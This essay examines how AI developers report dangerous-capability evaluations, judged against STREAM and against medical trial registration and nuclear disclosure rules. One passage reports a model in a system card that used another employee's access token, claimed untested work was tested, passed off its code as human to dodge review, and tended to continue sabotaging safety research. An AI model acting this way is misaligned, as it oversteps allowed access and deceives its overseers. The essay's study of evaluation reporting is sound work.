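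At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria, and eight of those were fully met by at least one report. The figure of 16 overstates how well each developer reported, because it combines the best parts of three reports. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

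None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They contained no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what would have overturned the conclusion.

Reed and colleagues had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently. The developers also wrote their reports before the standard existed. But the graded reports were some of the most detailed available. Other companies had published nothing for their main models, or too little to grade. Nobody appears to have published a newer grading against STREAM, so these figures describe models several generations old.

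The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on how openly they describe the way they build, test and distribute their models. Most of its questions have little to do with safety tests. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell partly because the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies.

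### Missing details of the test and the system

A small detail of the set-up can change a result substantially. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. Both figures were correct, but a reader who saw only the first, without the number of attempts, would have thought the model far weaker than it was.

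Weak elicitation can have the same effect. On part of a research benchmark, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet, although METR had already got 0.51 from the same version. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain the gap. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still wasn't dangerous, but the tests Meta had relied on did not show that.

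Readers usually lack the details they would need to spot such problems. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and looked for the settings needed to rerun each test, such as the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting.

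Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outside testers did. In the 180 cases where both had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outside testers gave 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers gave none.

Most of these results probably come from ordinary tests of ability, and some settings may have been lost when results were added to the database, which draws partly on public leaderboards. The headline figure also depends on what the project counts. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the project's live dashboard, covers more results and puts the share with a missing item at 78%. Either way, outsiders can rarely repeat a published test exactly. This matters because different organisations often get different results. In just over half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the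 same measure, their scores diverged by more than the project's 5% threshold.

A score is also hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version of the system was tested. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards so that it won't refuse, but this doesn't always reveal more of what it can do. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two biological and chemical tests. The training that stops a model refusing may also make it less capable, so it is safest to test both versions and report both results.

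Anthropic handled this well in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, again one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic states which version it used for each test. It also tested Fable 5, the public version, with its safeguards on in about 440 simulated misuse attempts. In over half of the conversations, the safeguards were triggered and an older model, Opus 4.8, took over.

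### Scores without a comparison or a pass mark

Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six biological and chemical tests alongside those of earlier Gemini models. This showed that the new model was better, but not whether it was good enough to be dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. This comparison makes the results much more worrying, even though the experts took a harder version of one test, which makes the model look stronger than it should.

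OpenAI's report on o3 included a human score for a virology test, but OpenAI used an easier format than the one the test's designers later recommended. The models had to choose a single correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When the designers asked the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a real improvement that the easier format had hidden. The designers published their recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might make the test too easy, and it clearly explained a similar change for another test.

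A common way to judge a new model's risk is to compare it with an earlier model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of checking that a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one already thought safe enough to release. This is reasonable when the new model is weaker, but if each model is slightly stronger than the last, the method has the same problem as Anthropic's CB-2 comparisons.

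Even when a report includes a human comparison, readers need to know which result would have changed the developer's conclusion. OpenAI wrote in its report on o3 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully with known biological threats. One of its four biology tests was close to saturation, and on the other three its models matched or beat the experts. OpenAI did not explain why these results put the model just below that threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon, but did not say what score would have changed that conclusion.

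Anthropic gave thresholds for many individual tests, but did not explain how they would combine into a higher risk rating. Its reports were also inconsistent. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated a set of biology tests and that the company no longer considered them valid for ruling out danger. In its next report, on Claude 4, it used the same tests and noted that the models were below the threshold, but did not mention this defeater.

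A developer can publish a rule without being bound by it. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may prefer to weigh all the evidence together. They suggest that it register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. The company could still change its mind, provided it explained why. This seems a modest request, particularly of OpenAI, which already sets indicative thresholds internally.

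### Unreported tests and dissent

Graders can't count tests that a report never mentions. Occasionally a developer discloses that it ran tests but doesn't publish the results. Meta announced that it had tested whether its Llama 4 models help with biological weapons and hacking, but did not publish what it found. Amazon did the same with its red-teaming of the Nova models.

STREAM can help only a little here. One of its criteria calls for developers to report the results of any major variations on a test, such as a run with different tools, or to state that they tried none. Lying about this is a bigger step than staying quiet, but nobody outside the company can check the statement without access to its records.

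Dissent is hard to see for the same reason. The public learned of David Robinson's criticisms of OpenAI from a magazine article after he left. Outside testers may also disagree with a developer, and whether readers hear about it depends on who chose the testers, who paid them, what they could see and who could edit their text.

Most reports used to leave out those terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports published by developers and outside testers between 2023 and 2025, and scored each from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information. The average score was 1.25 for what the testers had evaluated, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes conflicts of interest and how the testers were chosen and paid. Only three reports covered integrity, and they mostly described the people hired to provide human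 comparison scores rather than the testers. None stated when a result would become too old to rely on.

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on evaluations. One attributed the missing information partly to lack of time and partly to a belief that the technical details already showed the quality of the work. Others pointed out that developers give outside testers access voluntarily. A tester that publishes an account of its terms of access that the developer dislikes might not get access again, though the interviewees did not say this.

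The scoring was coarse, and practice has improved in places. For example, METR disclosed the terms of its work on Opus 5.5. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic printed the conclusions of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in the institute's own words. That is better than a paraphrase, but the institute is an outside party, so its conclusions don't show whether anyone inside Anthropic disagreed.

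### Bad results under reassuring summaries

A developer can publish every result and still mislead readers who stop at the summary. Simula, a Norwegian research centre, makes this criticism of Anthropic in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that the new model had got worse in three areas: compromising safety research, resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page) and handling conversations about self-harm. They write that Anthropic reported all three, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

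The charge is weakest on self-harm. Anthropic mentions "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm in the card's opening summary, though only after saying that the model generally performs similarly to earlier ones. It adds that it largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, on claude.ai. That change protects people who use Anthropic's own app, but companies that build products on the model write their own instructions.

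Simula's case is stronger on prompt injection. Anthropic calls the model's resistance to attacks "broadly comparable" to that of two predecessors. It highlights a record result on an outside company's prompt-injection test, and says the model scored between the two predecessors on coding and computer-use safety tests. This means the model scored worse than one of them, but Anthropic doesn't say which in the summary.

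The most serious charge concerns safety research. According to Simula, the UK institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. But the first conclusion the institute shared with Anthropic is that the model did not compromise such research in unprompted tests. Mythos 5 also refused part of a safety research task less often than its predecessors, in 7.2% of cases compared with 14.6% to 18.1%.

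The two accounts are compatible. The institute also ran tests that start partway through a transcript in which the model is already compromising the research, to see whether it continues. Simula's figure presumably comes from those tests. A model that continues sabotage already under way is worrying, particularly if it will work unsupervised for days, but that is a different danger from a model that starts sabotage by itself. Anthropic's opening summary includes neither finding, which supports Simula's complaint. But Simula's summary leaves out the test condition and the underlying rates, so readers can't tell whether "seven times" means a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

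Simula also criticises a safeguard that made the model perform worse on advanced tasks without telling the user. Users of the product would not have noticed this, but Anthropic disclosed it in the first version of the card, writing that its safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models "will not be visible to the user". Two days later, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that an Opus model would take over such requests, and revised the card.

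The summary of a long report can also easily contradict the detailed assessment by mistake. For its first 16 days, the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card gave the alignment risk as "low" in the opening summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment. The mistake made the model look slightly riskier than Anthropic believed, so it did not favor the company. Anthropic corrected the summary and recorded the change.

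Emphasis can also make a model look worse than it is. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI explains that it built its main test of banned content around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Without that explanation, a reader might multiply the error rate by the number of daily conversations and get a total that is far too high. The card still leaves the reader without a figure for how often the model fails in ordinary use.

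Simula also found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had ended up in the training data. The card also includes a good deal of unflattering detail. In one simulated task, Mythos 5 found another employee's access token, described using it as "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and used it anyway. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes the model claiming to have tested work it had not tested, and trying to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

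Some of these admissions also help Anthropic's case. The company presents the last two as shortcomings relative to human researchers, in the part of the card where it argues that the model can't yet replace them. They are still useful evidence, but they go against Anthropic's interest less than they appear to.

The card runs to more than 300 pages. Greater length reduces most kinds of omission, but it makes misplaced emphasis worse because more readers will rely on the summary. Anthropic could add a one-page table at the front listing every measure on which the new model did worse than the last one.

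### Reasons for withholding

Developers have four main reasons for leaving things out, and each covers less than they might wish.

| Reason | What it can justify leaving out | What it cannot justify leaving out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | Names of pathogens, laboratory steps, working attacks on safeguards | The number of questions, the scores, the human comparison |
| Trade secrets | Some methods and tools used in elicitation | The version tested, the safeguards in force, the pass mark |
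| Leakage of test questions | Nearly all of the questions | One example, the format, who wrote the questions |
| Pressure to release | A test or comparison that the company never ran, if it admits this | Results and disagreements that it already knows about |

Publishing a question about modifying a virus with a good answer might help the people the test is supposed to guard against. But a developer can black out the virus and the method and still let readers see how hard the question is, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. When a detail is too sensitive even for that, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish an attestation, which is the body's statement about what it saw. STREAM then treats the criterion as met. The same arrangement works for commercially valuable elicitation methods. Readers still have to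 trust the body that signs the statement, which the developer will usually have chosen.

Leakage is a good reason to keep a test private. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one question does little damage. That is true of a large test, but Anthropic's private set of questions on biological weapons had only 33. The company could write an extra question of the same kind and publish that instead. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the 33 questions required recall or planning.

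Pressure to release a model explains many omissions, but it rarely justifies them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their STREAM criteria and found that many need only a few sentences. A company that has run a test already knows, for example, how many questions it contained. Comparisons with human performance are harder to provide because recruiting experts takes time and money, and STREAM accepts a developer's explanation for not having one. Staufer and colleagues concede that fuller reporting could burden small organisations, which might have to take the time from testing, but this concern applies much less to the largest developers. Readers should also know if the safety team had only two days to study the results, which is why STREAM includes a criterion on the time available.

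None of the four reasons justifies hiding that a test took place. In one of STREAM's sample answers, a fictional company reports that it assessed 12 threat scenarios too dangerous to describe, and that the results did not call for a higher risk rating. Readers learn almost nothing about the scenarios, but they know the 12 assessments exist and can ask an independent body to review them.

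## Medicine and the rules that fix tests and reports in advance

A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application, and state beforehand exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results using those methods, and FDA statisticians check them against the raw data. Because the FDA has these records, outsiders can sometimes count the trials that a company never mentioned publicly, which they can't do for an AI developer's tests.

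*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals published about them.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as a success anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

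A doctor who read every article would have found 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 in 74, or 51%. If researchers had accurately reported the 11 trials misreported as successes, the doctor would have found 37 successes in 51, or 73%. Unpublished trials explain about half of the gap, and favourable misreporting explains the rest. Nine of the 11 articles omitted the result that the company had promised to judge the drug by.

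The drugs worked on average, but less well than they appeared to in journals. The typical benefit over a placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, or 32% higher. Turner and colleagues could not tell how many of the missing trials were withheld by companies and how many were rejected by journals.

Researchers outside psychiatry also often changed a trial's planned outcomes before publication. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), by Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, compared published articles with the original plans of 102 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 51 (62%) of the 82 trials with a stated main outcome, researchers had added, dropped or demoted a main outcome by the time of publication. None of the articles acknowledged the change.

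These changes favoured statistically significant results in 16 trials, favoured non-significant ones in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the rest, so not all of them were attempts to find a success. The evidence of bias is better for which outcomes the researchers reported fully. Among outcomes that measured benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for others. Among outcomes that measured harm, they were 4.7 times as high.

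Of the 49 researchers who answered a survey, 42 denied having any unreported outcomes, although their own plans and articles showed otherwise. This is a reason to be cautious about reporting standards such as STREAM, under which a developer can simply state that it tried no other versions of a test.

### The missing heart attacks in the Vioxx trial

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. The company's VIGOR trial compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, mainly to see which caused fewer stomach problems. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. In *Expression of Concern*, three of the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) wrote that the article had left out three heart attacks, all among patients taking Vioxx.

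Including the three missing cases, there were 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen, instead of 17 and four. This modestly increased an already alarming relative risk, from 4.25 to 5.00. But the article had attributed the difference to naproxen lowering the risk, and had suggested that the danger was limited to patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. All three missing cases were in the other, lower-risk group, where the count was 12 against four instead of nine against four. The corrected figure for that group was still too uncertain to establish a higher risk, but it no longer supported the article's reassuring contrast between the two groups.

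At least two of the article's authors had known about the three cases. An internal memo mentioned them on 5 July 2000, two weeks or more before the authors submitted their first revision. A computer disk also showed that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before its first submission. Curfman told HealthDay that a Merck editor had deleted the data.

The regulator learned of the three cases much sooner than the journal's readers did. Merck reported them to the FDA on 2 August 2000, and the FDA posted the full count online in February 2001, according to a timeline in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ. The editors who had published the article saw the new figure that year but assumed that the heart attacks had happened too late to be included. They learned otherwise in November 2005, when the memo emerged in a lawsuit against Merck.

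By then Merck had withdrawn the drug, in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (2026) reports that more than 80 million people had taken it. The paper multiplies that number by the trial's 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to get a possible 1.3 million extra cases. The true total is probably lower, since many people took the drug for much less time than the trial's patients did.

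Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date set in advance and did not materially change the article's conclusions. The editors answered in 2006 that the trial had stopped counting heart attacks a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. The trial therefore had an extra month to record the drug's benefit to the stomach, but not its harm to the heart. A plan made in advance can also be slanted, which is a good reason to publish it. Anyone who read both dates before the results came in could have asked why they differed.

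### How a bad system gets a clean result

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 10% of dangerous requests, and its developer tests it on a batch of 30. The chance of getting no dangerous answers is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If that happened, the formula for a run of passed tests would let the developer claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%. The claim would be false, but a developer who runs one batch could make it only about 4% of the time.

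If the developer runs 20 separate batches, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − (1 − 0.042)^20, or about 58%. If the developer publishes only that batch, readers see 30 refusals out of 30. If it had to register every batch before running it, readers would also know about the other 19 and would see roughly 60 failures in 600 tests.

This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. A team may reword the prompts, replace the automated grader or change how randomly the model picks its words, and sincerely believe the latest set-up is the best. It may also test 20 versions of the model during training and release the one that passed. If every version actually fails on 10% of prompts, the chosen one does too. A fresh batch of 30 prompts would reveal at least one failure 96% of the time, so a developer should always retest the version it picks.

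Drug companies face the same temptation, but each new trial takes years and costs a great deal of money, whereas an AI developer can run a batch of 30 prompts in minutes.

### What the medical rules require

Before the first patient joins a trial, the researchers register it in a public database, such as the American site ClinicalTrials.gov. They describe the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main result they will judge the treatment by, and say when they will measure it. The database dates and keeps every version of the entry, so anyone can see later whether the researchers changed the primary outcome.

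ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish a trial only if it had been registered in advance. The next year, registrations rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), who repeated the antidepressant study with newer drugs.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) made registration a legal duty for most American trials beyond the earliest stage. Whoever is responsible for the trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results, including side effects, within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. They can delay posting results for a product that the FDA has not yet approved. These duties apply even if no journal publishes the trial. The law originally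 allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day for violations.

A registry entry is only a summary, and a vague one leaves researchers room to choose how and when to measure an outcome. "Improvement in depression" could mean a better score on any of several questionnaires, filled in after four weeks or eight. The protocol, the full plan of the trial, is supposed to settle such questions. The 2025 version of SPIRIT, a checklist for writing protocols, has 34 items. Researchers should explain, for example, how they chose the number of patients, how they will record harms, what they will do about people who drop out, and when they would stop the trial early.

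CONSORT is the matching checklist for the published article. The 2025 version has 30 items. Authors state where readers can find the registration, protocol and statistical analysis plan, account for the patients from enrolment to analysis, and give results for every planned outcome. They may change an outcome after the trial starts, but they must report the change and the reason. Neither checklist is a law, so both depend on journals to enforce them.

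In 2020 an international group extended SPIRIT and CONSORT to cover trials of medical AI tools, such as programs that read scans. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items and CONSORT-AI adds 14. They cover the software version, how researchers chose its inputs and handled poor ones, the skill its users needed, and how its output affected decisions. Researchers should also analyse the tool's errors. An AI developer could use most of these items in a safety test with little change. Most items about patients would not apply, except in trials where people attempt a task with and without a model.

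### Whether the rules work

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large heart trials funded by the American government and published before 2000 had found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Only two of 25 did so among those published from 2000 onwards, when researchers had begun to register their primary outcomes.

Ordinary heart care had also improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and researchers may already have found the easiest gains. But about half of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure of heart health, which researchers could have presented as the main measure if registration hadn't been required. So registration probably caused at least part of the fall, though a comparison of two periods can't show how much.

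Registration doesn't help much if nobody compares the plan with the article. In a project called COMPare, an Oxford team led by Ben Goldacre compared the two for 67 trials published in late 2015 in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed CONSORT. The team found that 58 of the trials had misreported their outcomes seriously enough to need a correction. It wrote to the journal about each one, but the journals published only 23 of the letters.

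COMPare complained about changes to outcomes that researchers had not declared. Some editors objected that outcomes chosen in advance can be poor ones. This is true, and CONSORT allows for it, but it does not address COMPare's complaint. COMPare's results suggest that reviewers at even the best journals did not routinely check for undeclared changes.

Many trials also fail to meet the duty to post results. In *The Lancet* in 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre reported that of 4,209 trials due to post results under the FDAAA, 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all. Turner and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected over $5 billion in fines by 2022. They blamed a lack of political will.

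Turner and colleagues' follow-up is more encouraging. It covers 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs. (The follow-up counts one more negative trial among the older drugs than the 2008 study did.) The inflation of the drugs' average benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and almost vanished when they looked only at doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

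Of the eight negative trials that were not reported accurately, six were never published in a journal. The company behind the other two combined them in a single article and handled dropouts by a different method from the one planned, which made the combined result positive. A public protocol lets readers check for changes like this.

Turner and colleagues also list registry numbers for 22 of the 24 trials that reached a journal, and for none of the six that didn't. Some of the unregistered trials may have started before registration was routine, so this doesn't prove that registering a trial gets it published. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway.

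Overall, the medical record supports registration, with the large qualification that someone has to read the entries and penalise those who ignore them.

### Preregistration of AI tests

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for AI and describes a six-phase protocol. Testers set out their goals, design the test and write a project plan, then register all of this with a dated repository before they collect and analyse the data and draw conclusions. At the end, they add a final report to the registration and explain every departure from the plan. They can keep the registration private or share it only with a trusted reviewer, which would suit tests involving dangerous knowledge.

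Carro and colleagues tried the protocol on five existing studies and one hypothetical case. One of the existing studies searched for prompts that made OpenAI's GPT-3 say false things. The exercise shows that the protocol can describe many kinds of test, but it does not show whether registering a test changes what people report.

Others have recommended the practice in less detail. According to Carro and colleagues, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) treats preregistration as a gold standard. They add that the UK AI Security Institute says it already uses preregistration to speed up its testing while maintaining quality. In a draft on benchmark tests, NIST, the American standards agency, likens setting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

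Trials of how much a model helps people need a different plan, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers to complete before such a trial. It recommends stating each finding in a fixed form that names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. A company that used this form to report a two-day trial with a written plan could hardly then claim that its model doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

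Some AI researchers already register their studies. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests of AI, has a registered plan and a list of departures from it. Its stated guarantee is that the plan predates the paper's public posting, but that alone wouldn't show that the plan predates the data, which is what matters most.

### Why AI tests are harder to register

Release schedules are the most obvious obstacle to registering tests in advance. A safety team may have only days with the final model, and Carro and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't suit very short timelines. But a developer usually has its tests well before the model, and reuses many of them for the next release. It could register the questions, the grader and the pass mark months ahead and add the model's name later. I think a tight deadline justifies keeping the registration short, but not skipping it.

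Carro and colleagues also see little use for their protocol in routine tests with settled methods and decision rules. That seems too lenient when a developer runs dozens of routine tests and chooses which to publish. A one-line entry for each test would be enough to prevent this selective reporting.

A more serious difficulty is that testers need to change their methods as they go. Models reach top scores on old tests, and good elicitation takes trial and error. A tester who follows a rigid plan could get a clean result from a weak test. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, handles a similar problem by separating practice from the real test. Its researchers could learn freely from their early cases. Before the formal test, they fixed the data, the scoring and the stopping rule, limited the number of changes to the system, and committed to keeping every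 failed attempt. They could not tune the system on the formal data and then present the same data as new evidence.

Frequent changes to a registered plan are hard for readers to follow, even when researchers declare them all. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how researchers compare prediction models, logged 147 amendments to its plan and kept its negative results. This openness is admirable, but few readers will check that many amendments. A summary would need to identify those made after someone had seen a result they affected.

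Red-teamers can't list their attacks in advance, because their job is to invent them. The developer can still register how many people will attack the model, for how long, with what access, and what will count as a success. It should also be free to add tests to look for danger. If an unplanned test shows that the model can help with a weapon, that result should count in full. An unplanned test that finds nothing should get less weight, because the developer may have run several and reported only the most reassuring.

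The hardest problem is that an AI developer can see the results before it registers the test. A drug company can't know how a trial will end before patients have taken the drug, but an AI developer can run the whole test privately on Monday, register it under a genuine date on Tuesday and run it again on Wednesday.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a test that researchers registered for models that didn't exist yet. They first tried 11 set-ups on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, the set-ups, the rules for excluding answers and a definition of which future models would qualify. They then tested the six qualifying models that came out afterwards, so they could not have seen the results before registering the test.

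Registering tests in advance works well for outsiders, but a developer has early versions of its next model long before release. It would therefore have to register before training, or let someone else write new questions once the model is final. The second option seems more practical and also protects against training on the test.

Carro and colleagues suggest having a reviewer comment on the plan before the test. If the reviewer insists on even a small change, a developer that has already secretly run the test must run it again in a form it hasn't seen. The change would need to affect the results, because a developer could change something like the layout of the final table without running the test again.

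A weaker safeguard is to ask researchers what they did before registration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes a template for disclosing how many versions of a prompt they explored, which models they tried it on, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Someone who tried 15 prompts may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know that the registered prompt was one of 15. The template relies on researchers answering honestly, and the Danish survey shows how unreliable such answers can be. Checking them would require access to the developer's logs.

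Secrecy creates another loophole. A developer that can't publish a dangerous test could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its plan, a short code that lets anyone confirm later that the plan hasn't changed. This proves that the plan existed when the fingerprint was published, but not that it was the only one. The developer could publish fingerprints of 20 plans and reveal only the plan that turned out well. A registry would therefore have to number each developer's fingerprints and list any whose plans remain secret.

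Medicine also had an advantage in getting researchers to register their trials, because they wanted to publish in the leading journals, whose editors could refuse unregistered trials. AI developers publish system cards on their own websites, without needing an editor's approval. Turner and colleagues favour Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the article before anyone knows the result. An outside tester could similarly ask the developer to agree before the test that the tester will publish whatever it finds, but the developer could refuse.

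## Nuclear power and aviation and the duty to tell the regulator what matters

A company must report the tests named in its registered plan and answer the questions on a checklist, but neither requirement covers a fact that nobody thought to ask about. If a regulator asked Heron's makers only about the standard requests, they could truthfully answer that the chatbot refused them all, without mentioning the long conversations in which it gave the help. Nuclear and aviation law therefore also require a company that wants permission to run something dangerous to tell the regulator whatever is material, meaning whatever could affect the regulator's judgement, even if nobody asks.

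### The American nuclear rules

The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), section 50.9 of the federal nuclear regulations, sets out the duty for reactor owners in two short paragraphs. Paragraph (a) requires the information an owner gives the NRC, and the records it must keep by law, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". An owner can therefore break the rule with a letter that contains only true statements but omits something material.

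In 1976, the NRC settled what "material" means in a case about the North Anna plant in Virginia, whose owner had not reported a geological fault under the site. The agency held that information is material if it could influence a reasonable expert doing the agency's work. It can be material even if the expert did not rely on it and the owner did not mean to deceive anyone.

Heron's failures in long conversations are clearly material by that test. If the company also had a bad result that it blamed on a faulty grader, it would have to report that too, even if it sincerely considered the result worthless, because a reasonable expert would want to check the explanation.

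Under paragraph (b), an owner must tell the NRC, without being asked and within two working days, about information it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety. An owner that never identified the information as significant has not violated the paragraph. This protects an owner that honestly missed something. It also protects one that deliberately avoided looking, unless another rule required the inspection.

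A separate set of rules, Part 21, extends the duty to suppliers, who often know more than any of their customers. For example, a valve maker might discover that a batch of castings was weak, while each plant owns only one of the valves and has no reason to suspect it. According to the NRC's *Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 21*, the rules carry out a 1974 statute and apply to directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, operate or supply nuclear facilities. They must notify the NRC immediately of a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", unless they actually know that the agency already has adequate information about it.

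Part 21 also addresses companies that would rather not know about a defect. When a firm discovers that a part departs from its specification, it must evaluate the problem within 60 days, according to the eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*. A supplier that can't work out how the fault would affect a plant must tell its customers so that they can evaluate it. A director who knowingly fails to report can face a personal fine. An AI developer is in much the same position as a parts supplier when thousands of companies build products on its model.

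### What Davis-Besse told the NRC

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. The control rods enter its reactor through 69 tubes, called nozzles, in the reactor's steel lid, called the head. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes the head's carbon steel if it leaks out. In 2001, cracks running around the nozzles were found at a plant of similar design in South Carolina. Such cracks could cause a nozzle to blow out of the head.

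On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent reactor owners a bulletin about the cracks. The agency asked them to describe their inspections of the head over the past four years, including what they had found and anything that had limited their view of the bare metal. Plants at high risk, including Davis-Besse, had to inspect every nozzle by 31 December or justify waiting. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in April 2002 because stopping early would be expensive.

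The best account of what followed is a 2010 appeal court opinion in the case of David Geisen, one of the plant's engineering managers, which staff of the NRC (2010) attached to a filing. The engineer who drafted the description of the 2000 inspection wrote that it had covered 95% of the nozzles. A colleague, Prasoon Goyal, doubted this because boric acid had covered so much of the head. The next draft used "majority" instead, which became 90% after someone asked what it meant. Cook (2001) circulated a version with that figure in *Serial 2731 8-23-01 Prasoon's comments and resolution*, and Goyal objected again. He signed off the final letter, but later testified that he had been uncomfortable doing so because it misrepresented how thorough the inspections had been.

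FENOC sent the letter on 4 September and a supplement on 17 October. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) goes through the misleading passages one at a time.

| What FENOC wrote | What its own records showed |
|---|---|
| The two-inch gap above the head "does not impede a qualified visual inspection" | Reports from 1994 and 1996 said that staff could see little at the top of the head, because the openings were small and a camera had no room to move |
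| Nothing, when asked to describe limitations on access | Large deposits had blocked the view of the metal in 1998 and 2000 |
| The 2000 inspection found "some accumulation of boric acid deposits" | Photographs and video showed heavy deposits and signs of corrosion |
| "No visible evidence of nozzle leakage was detected" | The deposits were so large that staff could not inspect all the nozzles |
| In 1996, "No leakage was identified" | Staff had not inspected every nozzle in 1996 or cleaned the whole head |

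The fourth passage is the most instructive. Its statement that there was no evidence of leaks would be true even of a nozzle buried in boric acid, because nobody could see whether that nozzle leaked. The statement is reassuring only to readers who assume that the nozzles were visible.

FENOC did give figures in October, in a table covering every nozzle. An expert witness for the government later went through the inspection videos and counted again.

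| Inspection | Nozzles viewed, according to FENOC | Nozzles visible, according to the expert | Visible well enough for the inspection the NRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

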